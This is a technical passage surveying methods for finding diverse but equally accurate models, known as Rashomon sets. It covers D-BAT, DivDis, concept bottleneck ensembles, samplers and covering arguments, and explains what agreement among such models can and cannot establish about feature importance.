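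To compare the penalties fairly, they also made a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another, as D-BAT does. They first proved, for linear classifiers on a square, that D-BAT finds the true rule at a ratio of 0 and DivDis finds it at 0.5. At a ratio of 0, DivDis puts its boundary halfway between the two rules, and this boundary would classify 75% of evenly spread points correctly.

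They then used images that join a digit to a car or truck. Accuracy at recognizing the vehicle fell by up to 30 percentage points when the ratio moved away from each method's best value. Neither adjusting α nor training more models restored the lost accuracy. At a ratio of 1, the unlabelled images contain the same combinations as the labelled ones, so disagreement can't separate the rules.

The effect was smaller on photographs of faces, where gender predicted hair color perfectly in the labelled data. The table gives the accuracy of the hair color predictions.

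| Method | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis, trained in sequence | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method did best at the predicted ratio, but by less than two points. At a ratio of 0, which should favor D-BAT, DivDis was just as accurate. On these photographs, the exact ratio mattered much less than whether the unlabelled data broke the link between gender and hair color at all.

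An analyst usually cannot compute the ratio, because that requires knowing both the shortcut and the true labels. Benoit and colleagues suggest either estimating the ratio and mixing the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a particular ratio.

### The right network, and more than two models

Benoit and colleagues also varied the network's architecture and pretraining. They used the bird photographs and Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday object. The Office-Home training images are product photographs and clip art, and the test images are ordinary photographs. Replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which networks would do well.

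They then asked whether extra models could close that gap. For the second-best network on the bird photographs, they trained between two and five models and recorded the best model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. With D-BAT, it was 57.1% for every group size. Because D-BAT trains models in sequence, the third, fourth and fifth models never beat the better of the first two. With DivDis, the figures for two to five models were 49.4%, 51.7%, 49.6% and 48.4%, and larger groups, such as 64 heads, did worse. Pagliardini and colleagues had found that larger D-BAT groups did better than ordinary ensembles, but they measured the group's combined prediction.

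Which network works best with D-BAT also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a training set in which three rules gave the same labels: the true rule, one that a simple fully connected network learns easily, and one that a ResNet-18 image network learns easily. When the rule that is easy for the fully connected network was wrong on every unlabelled image, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy with that network and 56.7% with the ResNet, where guessing would score 50%. When the rule that is easy for the ResNet was wrong on every unlabelled image, D-BAT reached 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with the ResNet.

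A group of models can be large and diverse, as measured by disagreement, without containing any model close to the one an analyst wants. For example, if the correct labels for four unlabelled cases are all 0, seven models could label them 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111. Any two of these models disagree on at least half of the cases, yet none labels more than half correctly. Benoit and colleagues extend this example to 2N − 1 models for N cases, using a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes. If the networks are flexible enough, all these models can also fit the labelled data perfectly.

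In practice, D-BAT and DivDis find rules that the architecture learns easily, much as retraining does, rather than models that label new images at random. Benoit and colleagues took the labels that a D-BAT or DivDis model gave to CIFAR-10 images, trained two new networks on them, and measured how often the new networks agreed on other images. Agreement was 82% for D-BAT and 81% for DivDis, compared with 83% for the true labels and 63% when some of the labels were random. D-BAT, DivDis and retraining may therefore all miss a good network whose rule is hard to learn.

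### When diversity costs accuracy

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, studied what happens when training rewards different predictions on the labelled data themselves. They trained 574 ensembles, most with four networks, using four ways to encourage or discourage diversity. Their analysis divides the loss of an ensemble's averaged prediction into two parts:

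loss of the average prediction = average loss of the networks − diversity

For standard losses such as cross-entropy, the diversity term is never negative, and it is zero only when all the networks make the same prediction. Rewarding diversity helps if it increases this term by more than it increases the networks' average loss.

Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. For large networks, it harmed 61% of 134 ensembles and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, a moderate reward for diversity lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 71.1%, and a strong one lowered it to 70.2%. In 74% of 149 cases, discouraging diversity in ensembles of large networks improved their accuracy or left it about the same.

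Large networks are already right about most cases, which limits how often they can disagree. Two networks that are both 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of cases. They can disagree on 20% only if their average accuracy falls to 90% or less.

The same limit affects probabilities. Suppose two networks each give the correct class a probability of 40%. One can rise to 70% and the other fall to 10% without changing the average. But if both start at 98% and one falls by 30 points, the other can rise by only two, so the average drops to 84% at best.

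Training also cannot limit the extra disagreement to cases that the networks would otherwise get wrong, because nobody knows in advance which test predictions will be mistakes. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images that the reward affected most. As their explanation predicts, large networks that estimate a number instead of a class could benefit from diversity, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

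The limit on disagreement matters both for improving averaged predictions, which was Abe and colleagues' aim, and for the consensus rule, which requires each network to stay within the tolerance. Networks in a Rashomon set can rely on different features even when their predictions agree, but a reward for different predictions is not designed to find such networks.

### Disagreement away from the training data

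DivDis and D-BAT avoid part of this conflict because they reward disagreement only on the unlabelled data, so every model can still be right on the labelled data. Abe and colleagues note that earlier studies reported significant gains from diversity only for small networks or when other training data were available.

The conflict returns if the unlabelled cases resemble the labelled ones. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, some with tumors and some without. An ordinary network classified 80.3% of images from a new hospital correctly, so a second network that contradicted it on every image would have classified only 19.7% correctly. Pagliardini and colleagues got the best results with α at one millionth, the smallest value they tried. The better D-BAT network then reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different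 hospital. The researchers warn that too strong a penalty can force the second network to make errors when the first already works well on the unlabelled data.

A network that makes errors at a new hospital can still belong to a Rashomon set defined by accuracy at the old ones. It could refute a consensus statement about the old patients if it relied on different features to diagnose them. But Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a large network may disagree in an easier way, by learning to recognize images from the unlabelled collection and changing its answer only for those. It would then diagnose the old patients the same way as the first network, so its disagreement would provide no evidence about which features matter for diagnosing them.

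### Larger datasets and later methods

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) applied both methods, D-BAT and DivDis, to ImageNet with groups of five models. On slightly corrupted photographs, each group gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image with either method and 1.09 with retraining. On a set of difficult photographs, the averaged predictions were 37.8% accurate with D-BAT, 36.3% with DivDis and 39.9% with retraining. All the models shared the same frozen pretrained network except for its last two layers, so the experiment may have left them too little room to differ.

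Rubinstein and colleagues proposed rewarding disagreement on difficult training images instead, which removes the need for unlabelled data. In the version that was best at detecting corrupted images, the five models gave five different answers to almost every ordinary test image. At most one of the five can be right, so these models must have averaged about 20% accuracy or less, compared with 85.4% for a single ordinary model. A version chosen to detect unfamiliar kinds of object disagreed much less on ordinary images, averaging 1.36 different answers per image, compared with 4.68 per photograph from iNaturalist, whose classes are not in ImageNet.

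Some later methods also use disagreement as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several heads to disagree on unlabelled data and treats the inputs they disagree on most as likely outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) creates its own unfamiliar inputs by blurring each training image with a probability of 30%. The heads are trained to label the clean images correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones.

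Both methods still depend on the choice of inputs. Blurring a red circle makes its shape harder to see but does not produce a red square, so it does little to make a network use shape instead of color. A head that disagrees about blurred images may be useful as a warning signal without being a different kind of good model.

Rewarding networks for making different predictions has not clearly helped in recent work either. In Yunis's language models, three such rewards were among the objectives that failed to beat retraining.

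A search can also fail to find disagreement because of the penalty it uses. Training cannot directly maximize the number of cases on which two models disagree, because that number does not change smoothly with the weights, so methods use a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) finds that some of these substitutes are inconsistent, meaning that minimizing them perfectly can fail to maximize actual disagreement. The paper places D-BAT in the same family of methods. A good model that contradicts a consensus statement may therefore exist even if a search with an inconsistent substitute finds none.

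## Training ten concept-based networks together

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Many Ways to be Right*, trained ten networks together. Each network computes a list of named concepts before its final answer, and the training rewarded the networks for scoring these concepts differently while keeping all ten accurate. Rewarding different predictions would have been a poor way to find networks that give the same answer for different reasons. The ten networks come close to the small, diverse group that Laberge and colleagues had suggested. Feng and colleagues have since revised the paper and retitled it *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*.

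### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. A concept encoder gives the image a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "stripes" or "ocean", and a classifier then computes the label from those scores alone. Training minimizes

L_label + λ · L_concept

where L_label is the loss on the labels, L_concept is the loss on the concepts, and λ sets the balance between them. The training data must therefore include concept labels. People had already supplied these for AwA2, a collection of animal photographs with 85 concepts, and for CUB, a collection of bird photographs. CIFAR-10 has none, so Feng and colleagues generated them with CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. Concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore measures agreement with CLIP.

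The design also lets a user correct a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), correcting two concepts on a knee X-ray task reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) cautions that the value of such corrections depends on which concepts people check. Their value would also vary between models in a diverse group, because correcting "stripes" has little effect on a model that gives stripes almost no weight.

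An earlier method, from *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), draws many candidate models with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, drops those below a minimum accuracy, and keeps a small, diverse subset. It can choose only among the candidates the sampler finds. Feng and colleagues instead make diversity part of the training objective.

### One backbone with ten sets of adapters

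All ten models share a backbone, a pretrained image network whose weights stay fixed. Each model has its own concept layer, its own classifier and its own adapters, which are small trainable modules inside the backbone. For a vision transformer, Feng and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with

W + UV

where U has only r columns and V only r rows. A matrix W of 384 by 384 has 147,456 weights. With r = 8, the value in their experiments, U and V together have 6,144, or about 4% as many. For ResNet-18, they used small convolutional adapters instead.

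On CIFAR-10, the ten models have 2.9 million trainable weights, or 1.3% of the 217.2 million in ten separate networks. The saving in storage is smaller because the models also need the shared backbone, which brings their total to about 25 million weights, roughly a ninth as many as ten separate networks.

Feng and colleagues use the term "Rashomon slice" for the part of the Rashomon set that meets extra design constraints, which here are the bottleneck design, the shared backbone and the fixed list of concepts. They also use the term for the ten trained models, although these are only a sample of the good models that meet the constraints.

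### Rewarding different concept scores

For M models, the training objective is

maxₘ L_label(m) + λ · [ maxₘ L_concept(m) − (α/M) · Σₘ D(m) ]

where D(m) is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between model m's concept scores and those of the other models. The objective uses the highest loss in the group because an average could hide a failure. If nine models have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1.0, the average is only 0.19. The diversity term is an average, however, so two of the ten models can still be near copies if the others differ enough.

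The number α sets the strength of the diversity reward. The program recalculates it during training by passing the average gradient size through a sigmoid function. α starts at 0.5 to 0.6 because the frozen backbone keeps the gradients small, and it stays above 0.5 because the sigmoid of a positive number always does, so the strength hardly changes.

Models can earn the diversity reward while still judging every concept correctly, because they can differ in how strongly they score each concept. Suppose a positive score means a concept is present, a negative score means it is absent, and a larger magnitude means more confidence. For a photograph of a tiger, two models could both score "stripes", "orange" and "ocean" as (6, 6, −6). Their concept loss would be almost zero, but their diversity would be zero. If one model's scores are instead (6, 1, −1) and the other's are (1, 6, −1), both still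 judge all three concepts correctly. The concept loss rises by about 0.21, while the cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.34. With λ = 1 and α = 0.5, the diversity reward is 0.33, which exceeds the added concept loss, so the objective favors the second pair.

The choice of scale matters in this example. If the program first converted the scores to probabilities, the second pair's similarity would be 0.96 and the reward only 0.02, too small to make up for the extra loss.

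On AwA2, the ten models judged 98.9% of concepts correctly on average, so two typical models can disagree about whether a concept is present in at most about 2% of cases. Yet the similarity of their concept scores, measured by centered kernel alignment, averaged only 0.34, compared with 0.92 for retrained networks. The models mostly detect the same concepts but score them with different strengths. A classifier can also use information in those strengths that the concept names do not describe, a problem known as concept leakage.

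### Processing one model at a time

To compute gradients, a training program normally stores the intermediate results of every layer. Training ten models together would require storing ten sets of these results at once. Feng and colleagues avoid this in three steps:

- The program runs every model on the same images and keeps only the concept scores and predictions.
- It computes the objective from these ten sets of outputs.
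- It reruns one model at a time, computes that model's gradients, and discards its intermediate results before starting on the next.

Running each model forward a second time adds about a third to the computation, assuming the common rule of thumb that computing gradients takes about twice as long as running a network forward.

On AwA2 and CIFAR-10, this scheme and the adapters together reduced memory use from 37.09 GiB for ten separate networks to 2.81 GiB. The larger figure is the right baseline when ten full networks must train together because the objective compares them. Ordinary retraining can train the networks one after another, which should need only about 3.7 GiB at a time. The method therefore makes joint training possible on one graphics processor but saves little memory compared with retraining.

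### Different reasons with similar accuracy

Feng and colleagues trained groups of ten models on four datasets, using the adapters and four other methods. The table gives the results for AwA2. In the "separate classifiers" group, the models share one concept encoder and are trained with a reward for different predictions. The "joint full networks" group consists of ten complete networks trained with a reward for different concept scores. Concept-use similarity compares the SHAP importance of each concept in two models, and equals 1 when they use the concepts in the same proportions. The last column gives the number of distinct concepts among the ten models' top-ten lists.

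| Method | Label accuracy | Disagreement between two models | Concept-use similarity | Concepts in the top-ten lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 93.1% | 7.6% | 0.93 | 43 |
| Dropout | 91.4% | 6.1% | 1.00 | 19 |
| Separate classifiers | 92.9% | 1.5% | 0.98 | 33 |
| Joint full networks | 92.6% | 7.9% | 0.16 | 67 |
| Adapters | 96.2% | 2.7% | 0.20 | 59 |

Two adapter models disagreed on fewer images than two retrained networks did, but the concepts they relied on differed much more. Ranking the two groups by predictive multiplicity would therefore put them in the wrong order for an analyst who wants different explanations. The group with separate classifiers was trained with a reward for different predictions, but its members still used the concepts in almost the same way.

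The variety comes mainly from the training objective. Ten full networks trained with the same kind of reward differed in their use of concepts about as much as the adapter models did, while ten networks retrained without it differed less. The adapters reduce the computation needed for training and may also explain the higher accuracy, since the frozen backbone keeps what it learned earlier. If the Rashomon set allowed models to be at most three percentage points less accurate than the average adapter model, the average retrained network would fall just outside it.

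Ten top-ten lists drawn at random from 85 concepts would contain about 61 different concepts on average, so a count of 59 is close to chance. The count shows that the lists overlap very little, but it cannot show that the networks' reasons are sensible, because random importance scores would give a similar count.

On CIFAR-10, the top-ten lists contained 49 concepts, compared with 36 for retraining. Concept accuracy was slightly lower than with retraining (88.4% against 89.1%), and label accuracy was slightly higher.

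For CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, Feng and colleagues gave the models only six concepts, so every top-ten list contained all six, whatever the method. The models could differ only in how they weighted the concepts, and they differed little, with a concept-use similarity of 0.87 for the adapter models and 0.96 for the retrained networks.

The results were weaker with ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the adapter models reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for retrained ones. Feng and colleagues also tested a simpler design that leaves the backbone unchanged and places one adapter after it. On CIFAR-10, this design was more accurate (95.8%), and its models differed just as much from one another in how they used concepts. Adapters inside the backbone helped more on AwA2, where the similarity between models in concept use was 0.11, compared with 0.41 for the simpler design.

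In the vision transformer, the models' weights stayed similar in the early layers and diverged in the last few. Some of the early similarity comes from the design, since all the models add small changes to the same matrices. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues let the adapters differ in only one layer at a time. On CIFAR-10, deeper layers tended to produce more diversity, with little change in accuracy. On CUB, most measures of diversity hardly depended on the layer.

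### Several reasons for one animal

Feng and colleagues show how the models classify a photograph of a tiger. One relies on "orange", "buckteeth" and "stalker", along with surroundings such as "jungle". Another combines "stripes" and "hunter" with negative weights on "weak" and "vegetation", so those two concepts count against the tiger label. A third relies mainly on "meat", which helps separate tigers from sheep and beavers.

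"Orange", "stripes" and "stalker" count in favor of "tiger" in many of the models, though not in all. Feng and colleagues point out such agreements but do not compute a partial order. On AwA2, a partial order would probably rank few pairs of concepts. If ten models ranked 85 concepts independently, all ten would agree on the order of about seven of the 3,570 pairs by chance. Real models agree on more pairs than that, but models trained to weight concepts differently will leave most pairs incomparable.

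In one model, "plankton" has a negative weight and a low score for the tiger photograph, yet SHAP gives it a large positive contribution. Feng and colleagues suggest that SHAP's approximations or a correlation with greenery may be responsible. A simpler explanation is that the absence of plankton is evidence for a tiger, because plankton is associated with sea animals. In a linear classifier, a concept's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its score and its average score. For example, a weight of −2, a score of 0 and an average of 0.2 give a contribution of −2 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.4.

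Other reasons are harder to defend. One model relies mainly on "ocean" to recognize a blue whale, which Feng and colleagues call spurious. Many of AwA2's concepts, such as "meat" and "hunter", are also invisible in most photographs. The dataset assigns concepts by species, not by picture, so a network can predict "meat" correctly by first recognizing the tiger, in which case "meat" is not the reason for its answer.

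Different concept names can also describe nearly the same evidence. For a lazuli bunting, a small blue songbird, one model relies on a blue back and blue feathers under the tail, and another on a blue nape and blue wings. The cosine similarity treats "blue nape" and "blue wing" as no more alike than "blue nape" and "long bill". These two models resemble the networks of Teney and colleagues that used different pixels of the same digit.

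Feng and colleagues chose the five tiger models they discuss from the group of ten because these had the most informative and diverse patterns, and they picked the 15 concepts in the comparison by hand. The example therefore shows how much the models can differ, not how much two of them typically do. Explanations also vary with the method that produces them, as Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, though they can help people choose between similarly accurate models.

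### What the ten models leave out

The frozen backbone limits which models the search can find. The adapters can change how the backbone processes an image, so the search has more freedom than the method of Donnelly and colleagues, which varies only the last layer. But a concept ranking that holds in all ten models could still fail in a network with a different backbone, or in one that uses evidence missing from the concept list.

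The user also has to choose the number of models. When Feng and colleagues increased it from 10 to 25, label accuracy did not fall on either CIFAR-10 or CUB, but concept accuracy dropped slightly. On CIFAR-10, the models' concept scores became slightly more alike. On CUB, one similarity measure fell while another rose, so it is unclear whether the extra models added variety. Feng and colleagues propose that future methods could add models until new ones become redundant, which would require a definition of redundancy, such as the minimum distance between models in a mathematical packing.

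A user who finds a spurious concept in one model can switch to another model in the slice. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* describes an alternative in which experts remove the unwanted concepts and retrain the model. Switching is faster, but it works only if one of the ten models already avoids the problem.

### Picking the model that suits

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that equally accurate models can differ in how fairly they treat groups of people. A developer could therefore search the slice for a fairer model without giving up much accuracy. A developer with other aims could choose the model with the most acceptable explanation and not disclose the others.

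Black and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two credit-scoring models make identical predictions, but one model's explanation refers to gender and the other's to income and tax payments. A lender could present the second model without changing any decision. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, found that automated searches could identify an accurate model with a convenient explanation for many datasets, but not all.

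One remedy is to set the selection criteria before anyone sees the explanations. Black and colleagues call such criteria a "meta-rule". For a loan model, the rule might require the model to be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. Developers would record why they chose each requirement and how limited time and money restricted their search. If several models qualified, the developers could take a majority vote of the models or choose one at random, and they would have to justify the method they used.

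Fixing the rule in advance matters because cherry-picking is hard to detect later. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that describe how a case would have to change to get a different result. So many valid explanations exist that even an auditor with full access to the process may not be able to tell cherry-picked ones from ordinary ones. The paper therefore recommends prioritizing standard procedures and reproducibility over later detection.

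Another remedy is to report the whole slice instead of one chosen model, so that readers can see whether the favored explanation is typical of the ten. This only partly solves the problem, because an analyst could train several slices with different backbones or concept lists and report only the most convenient one.

Publishing more models can also expose the training data. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, tested this with collections of good decision trees for the COMPAS data. The more diverse the collection, the more accurately an attacker could reconstruct the training records. Diversity also made the collection more robust, because its owner could switch to another tree if one was attacked.

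## Testing whether a few models can stand for the whole set

If ten diverse networks all support a statement, either every good model supports it or the ten have missed the ones that don't. The only sure way to tell which is to compare the small group with the complete set. Xin and colleagues could do this for decision trees because TreeFARMS lists every good tree.

For four datasets, one study computed the lowest and highest importance of each feature across all the good decision trees. It then drew five random samples each of 1%, 5% and 25% of the trees, and computed the same range from each sample. A 25% sample was usually enough to recover the true range.

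A quarter of such a set can be many thousands of trees. The sample has to be this large because a range depends on the most extreme trees, and there may be few of them. If only ten trees give a feature an importance close to its maximum, a random 25% of the set includes none of them about 6% of the time, and a random 1% includes none about 90% of the time.

These samples were also better than any from ordinary training, because every good tree was equally likely to be selected. Given the same three seconds as TreeFARMS, random forests found only about 200 of the 265,000 good trees for the COMPAS data.

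*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) describes sampled sets of complex models as useful approximations from which researchers can compute meaningful statistics. Sampled sets work better for averages than for consensus statements.

### A sampler that rescales the inputs

*Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) proposes two axioms for any method that samples a Rashomon set. "Generalizability" means that the method accepts any reference model and any loss function. "Implementation sparsity" means that it returns a small group of good models with diverse attributions. They report that their sampler finds a comparable or wider range of explanations than exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models.

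Li and colleagues had described the sampler in their 2024 preprint. It takes one trained model f_ref and multiplies each input by an adjustable number:

f(x) = f_ref(τ₁x₁, τ₂x₂, …, τₚxₚ)

When every τ is 1, f is the reference model. The search picks one feature and changes its τ until the loss rises slightly, then records the result as a new model. It repeats this with a higher allowed loss each time until the allowed loss reaches the tolerance, then starts again with another feature. The search requires no training and no smooth loss, so it also works for random forests.

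Li and colleagues score a sampler in two ways. The search efficiency ratio is the share of the models it tried that are good. This ratio is 1 for their sampler, which stops at the tolerance, and lower for retraining from random weights. The functional explanation range measures how much the explanations vary. A feature's importance is the rise in loss when its values are scrambled, and the range is the difference between the highest and lowest importance in the sample, summed over all features. The score can also include interactions between features.

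In one experiment, models had to find the two roots of a quadratic equation from its coefficients a, b and c, using 12,000 random equations. Li and colleagues applied the sampler to an ordinary neural network, a random forest, and a network trained to satisfy the equation without seeing the correct roots. The true importance of each coefficient can be calculated from the formula for the roots, and is 17.6 for a, 13.5 for b and 0.8 for c. Li and colleagues report that the sampled ranges contained these values.

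The next experiments used neural networks as reference models on real datasets. On the COMPAS data, TreeFARMS had the widest range for single features, and the sampler came second. The sampler had the widest range for interactions between two features. The comparison also included *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), an earlier method that maps each good model to a list of its feature importances. It drew more models than the sampler but did not consistently find a wider range.

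### What a wide range leaves out

Two groups of models can have the same functional explanation range but support different conclusions. Suppose the importances of features A and B are (5, 3) in one model and (3, 1) in another. Each feature's importance varies by 2, which adds up to a range of 4, and A is more important than B in both models. A second group with importances (3, 1) and (1, 3) also has a range of 4, but A is more important in one model and B is more important in the other.

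The comparison with TreeFARMS is also between networks and decision trees. A sample of rescaled networks can have as wide a range as the good trees without representing either all the good trees or all the good networks. Li and colleagues could not include every tree either, because TreeFARMS returned more than 20,000 for COMPAS at a tolerance of 10%. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) samples good models from several model classes and finds that feature importance varies between them, which calls into question the common practice of interpreting data through only one class.

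The sampler can also miss much of the range within a single class. In the house-price regression, the reference model has weights (0.5, 0.5). With a tolerance of 0.1, the sampler can multiply floor area by anything from 0.37 to 1.63, which is equivalent to setting its weight between 0.18 and 0.82. In these models, scrambling floor area raises the loss by 0.18 to 0.82. In another good model, (1.2, −0.2), it raises the loss by 2.71. The sampler does not find this model because it would have to change both weights at once.

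The 2024 preprint includes a theorem that a feature's importance is most extreme when the search changes that feature. In this example, it holds among models that differ from the reference in one input, but not across the whole Rashomon set.

Rescaling also cannot make a model use a feature that the reference model does not use. If the weight on rooms is zero, multiplying the number of rooms by ten does not change the prediction. A network that relies only on the digit in a collage will still not use the vehicle, however much the sampler brightens it.

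The sparsity axiom does not ensure much diversity. In the 2024 version, two models count as redundant only if they give every feature exactly the same importance, so a sample full of near copies would satisfy the axiom.

### What agreement among random draws proves

Independent retraining does give a guarantee, though a limited one. Suppose a share p of the good networks that a training procedure produces contradict a statement. The probability that n independent networks all support it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do all support it, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

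p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n when n is large. The last column of the table shows the bound for an analyst who trains networks with 12 features and then looks for statements on which they agree. Twelve features give 132 statements of the form "A matters more than B", and each is another chance to be misled. To cover them all at once, this bound uses an error rate of 5% divided by 132.

| Networks that all agree | Bound for one statement chosen in advance | Bound for all 132 statements |
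|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 55% |
| 50 | 6% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A statement can be true for ten retrained networks and still be false for a quarter of all retrained networks. The upper bound on that fraction never reaches zero, however many networks are tested and found to fit the statement.

The bound also covers only the networks that this training procedure tends to produce. In the collage experiment, training thousands more ordinary networks would have lowered the bound without providing any information about networks that use the vehicle.

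The bound does not apply to networks trained to differ, because they are not independent. Ten networks trained together are a single draw from a procedure that produces groups of ten, so n is 1. If all ten agree, the analyst can conclude only that at most 95% of such groups would contain a network that disagrees.

### Why random draws understate extremes

A sample can accurately show how common disagreement is among the good models and still miss how far those models extend. Suppose the good models fill a ball of radius 1 in a space of 1,000 weights, and a program draws 100 of them uniformly at random. Along any one axis, the good models range from −1 to 1, but their standard deviation is about 0.032. The largest of 100 values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the sample reaches only about 8% of the radius along that axis. A million draws would reach about 15%.

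Suppose the difference between feature A's attribution and feature B's depends only on a model's position along this axis, and that A's minus B's is 0.2 at the center of the ball. Across all the good models, this difference ranges from −0.8 to 1.2. In a sample of 100, the lowest difference is typically about 0.12, so every sampled model ranks A above B. Fewer than one in ten billion models in the ball rank B higher, but under the consensus rule they are enough to make the pair incomparable.

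This is the best argument for training networks to differ, because searching for unusual models could find parts of the set that random draws almost never reach.

### The most distant models can agree

Choosing the most distant models can also mislead. The two good house-price models that are farthest apart lie at the ends of the ellipse's long axis, at (1.207, −0.207) and (−0.207, 1.207). They differ strongly on which feature matters, but the weights in each sum to 1, so both predict a price of 1.0 for a house one standard deviation above average in area and rooms. An analyst who saw only these two might conclude that all good models predict that price, when their predictions range from 0.68 to 1.32.

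This happens because the ellipse is long in one direction and short in the other. Maximizing distance selects the two models at the ends of the long axis, which do not differ along the short axis.

Adding more models does not help if the training objective rewards the wrong kind of diversity. If it rewards the average squared distance between four models, the best solution puts two identical models at each end of the long axis. The six squared distances add up to 16, compared with about 8.4 for one model at each end of each axis, even though the second arrangement would reveal the full range of prices. The objective used by Feng and colleagues also averages diversity over the group.

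A better rule here is to add whichever good model is farthest from its nearest neighbor in the sample. If an analyst starts with the two end models, the third will be (0.66, 0.66) or (0.34, 0.34), the models that predict the highest and lowest prices for the house.

### Packing and covering

A group of good models is a packing with distance r if every two of them are more than r apart, so the group contains no near copies. It is a cover with radius r if every good model, including those outside the group, is within r of some member. A cover therefore leaves no large gaps in the set.

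If a packing is full, meaning that every other good model is within r of at least one member, it is also a cover with radius r. A packing that still has room for more models may cover the set poorly.

A cover can prove a statement about every good model if the relevant quantity does not change too quickly. Let g(f) be that quantity, such as A's attribution minus B's in model f, and suppose it changes by at most K for each unit of distance between models. If every good model is within r of a sampled one, then for every good model f

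g(f) ≥ (lowest value of g in the sample) − K·r

If the right-hand side is positive, then g is positive in every good model. A diverse sample is therefore enough when it leaves only small gaps and the conclusion changes little across those gaps.

For example, an analyst might want to show that every good house-price model predicts a positive price for the house above. The predicted price is the sum of the two weights, so K is √2. The two end models both predict exactly 1.0. With only those two, the largest gap is 1.03, and the formula guarantees only that the price is above about −0.45. Adding the best model, (0.5, 0.5), which also predicts 1.0, reduces the largest gap to 0.54. Every good model must then predict at least 1 − 1.41 × 0.54, or about 0.24, so the predicted price is always positive.

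### The cost of a cover

Covering a network's weight space would take far too many models. If each model represents the networks within a certain radius of it, halving that radius multiplies the number of models needed by about 2ᵈ for a network with d weights. Covering a 1,000-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰¹.

A cover of behaviors or explanations can be much smaller, but the right distance between models depends on the conclusion being drawn. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) condenses a Rashomon set by removing models that duplicate another's predictions and then clustering the rest. This suits its aim of averaging predictions. The paper also gives an example with two perfectly correlated features, where one good model uses the first feature and another uses the second. The two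 models make the same predictions, so the procedure would discard one. The remaining model would make one feature seem essential and the other useless.

For a ranking of features, a small representative sample of the Rashomon set always exists. With 12 features there are 66 pairs, and any one model in the set without ties orders every pair, so the whole set can agree on at most those 66 orderings. For each ordering that the set doesn't agree on, at least one model in the set is a counterexample. The first model plus one counterexample for each such ordering gives a sample of at most 67 models with exactly the same partial order as the whole set, even if the set is infinite. This applies to one set of rankings, such as the attributions for one input, and another input may need different counterexamples.

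The analyst still has to find these models and know that the sample is complete. A computer can check a sample of decision trees against the full list, but no such list exists for neural networks, so nobody can be sure how much the sample misses.

### Networks that repel each other

Repulsive ensembles spread networks out according to a stated probability distribution instead of pushing them as far apart as possible. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, aim at the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples. They train n networks together. At each step, the weights wᵢ of network i move in the direction

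∇ log p(wᵢ | data) − [ Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ] / [ Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ]

where both gradients are taken with respect to wᵢ. The first term moves the network toward settings with a higher posterior probability. In the second, k measures how close two networks are, usually with the formula exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/h), where h controls how far the repulsion reaches. This term pushes the network away from its neighbors.

In most diversity training, the user chooses how strongly to reward difference, but in D'Angelo and Fortuin's method the strength of the repulsion between networks follows from the theory. They show that as the number of networks grows without limit, the distribution of the networks converges to the posterior distribution.

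A small group can be far from that limit. Suppose there is only one weight, its posterior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and h is 1. Two networks then settle about 0.52 on either side of the center. A statement that fails only for weights more than 2 from the center holds for both networks, although about 5% of the posterior lies in that region.

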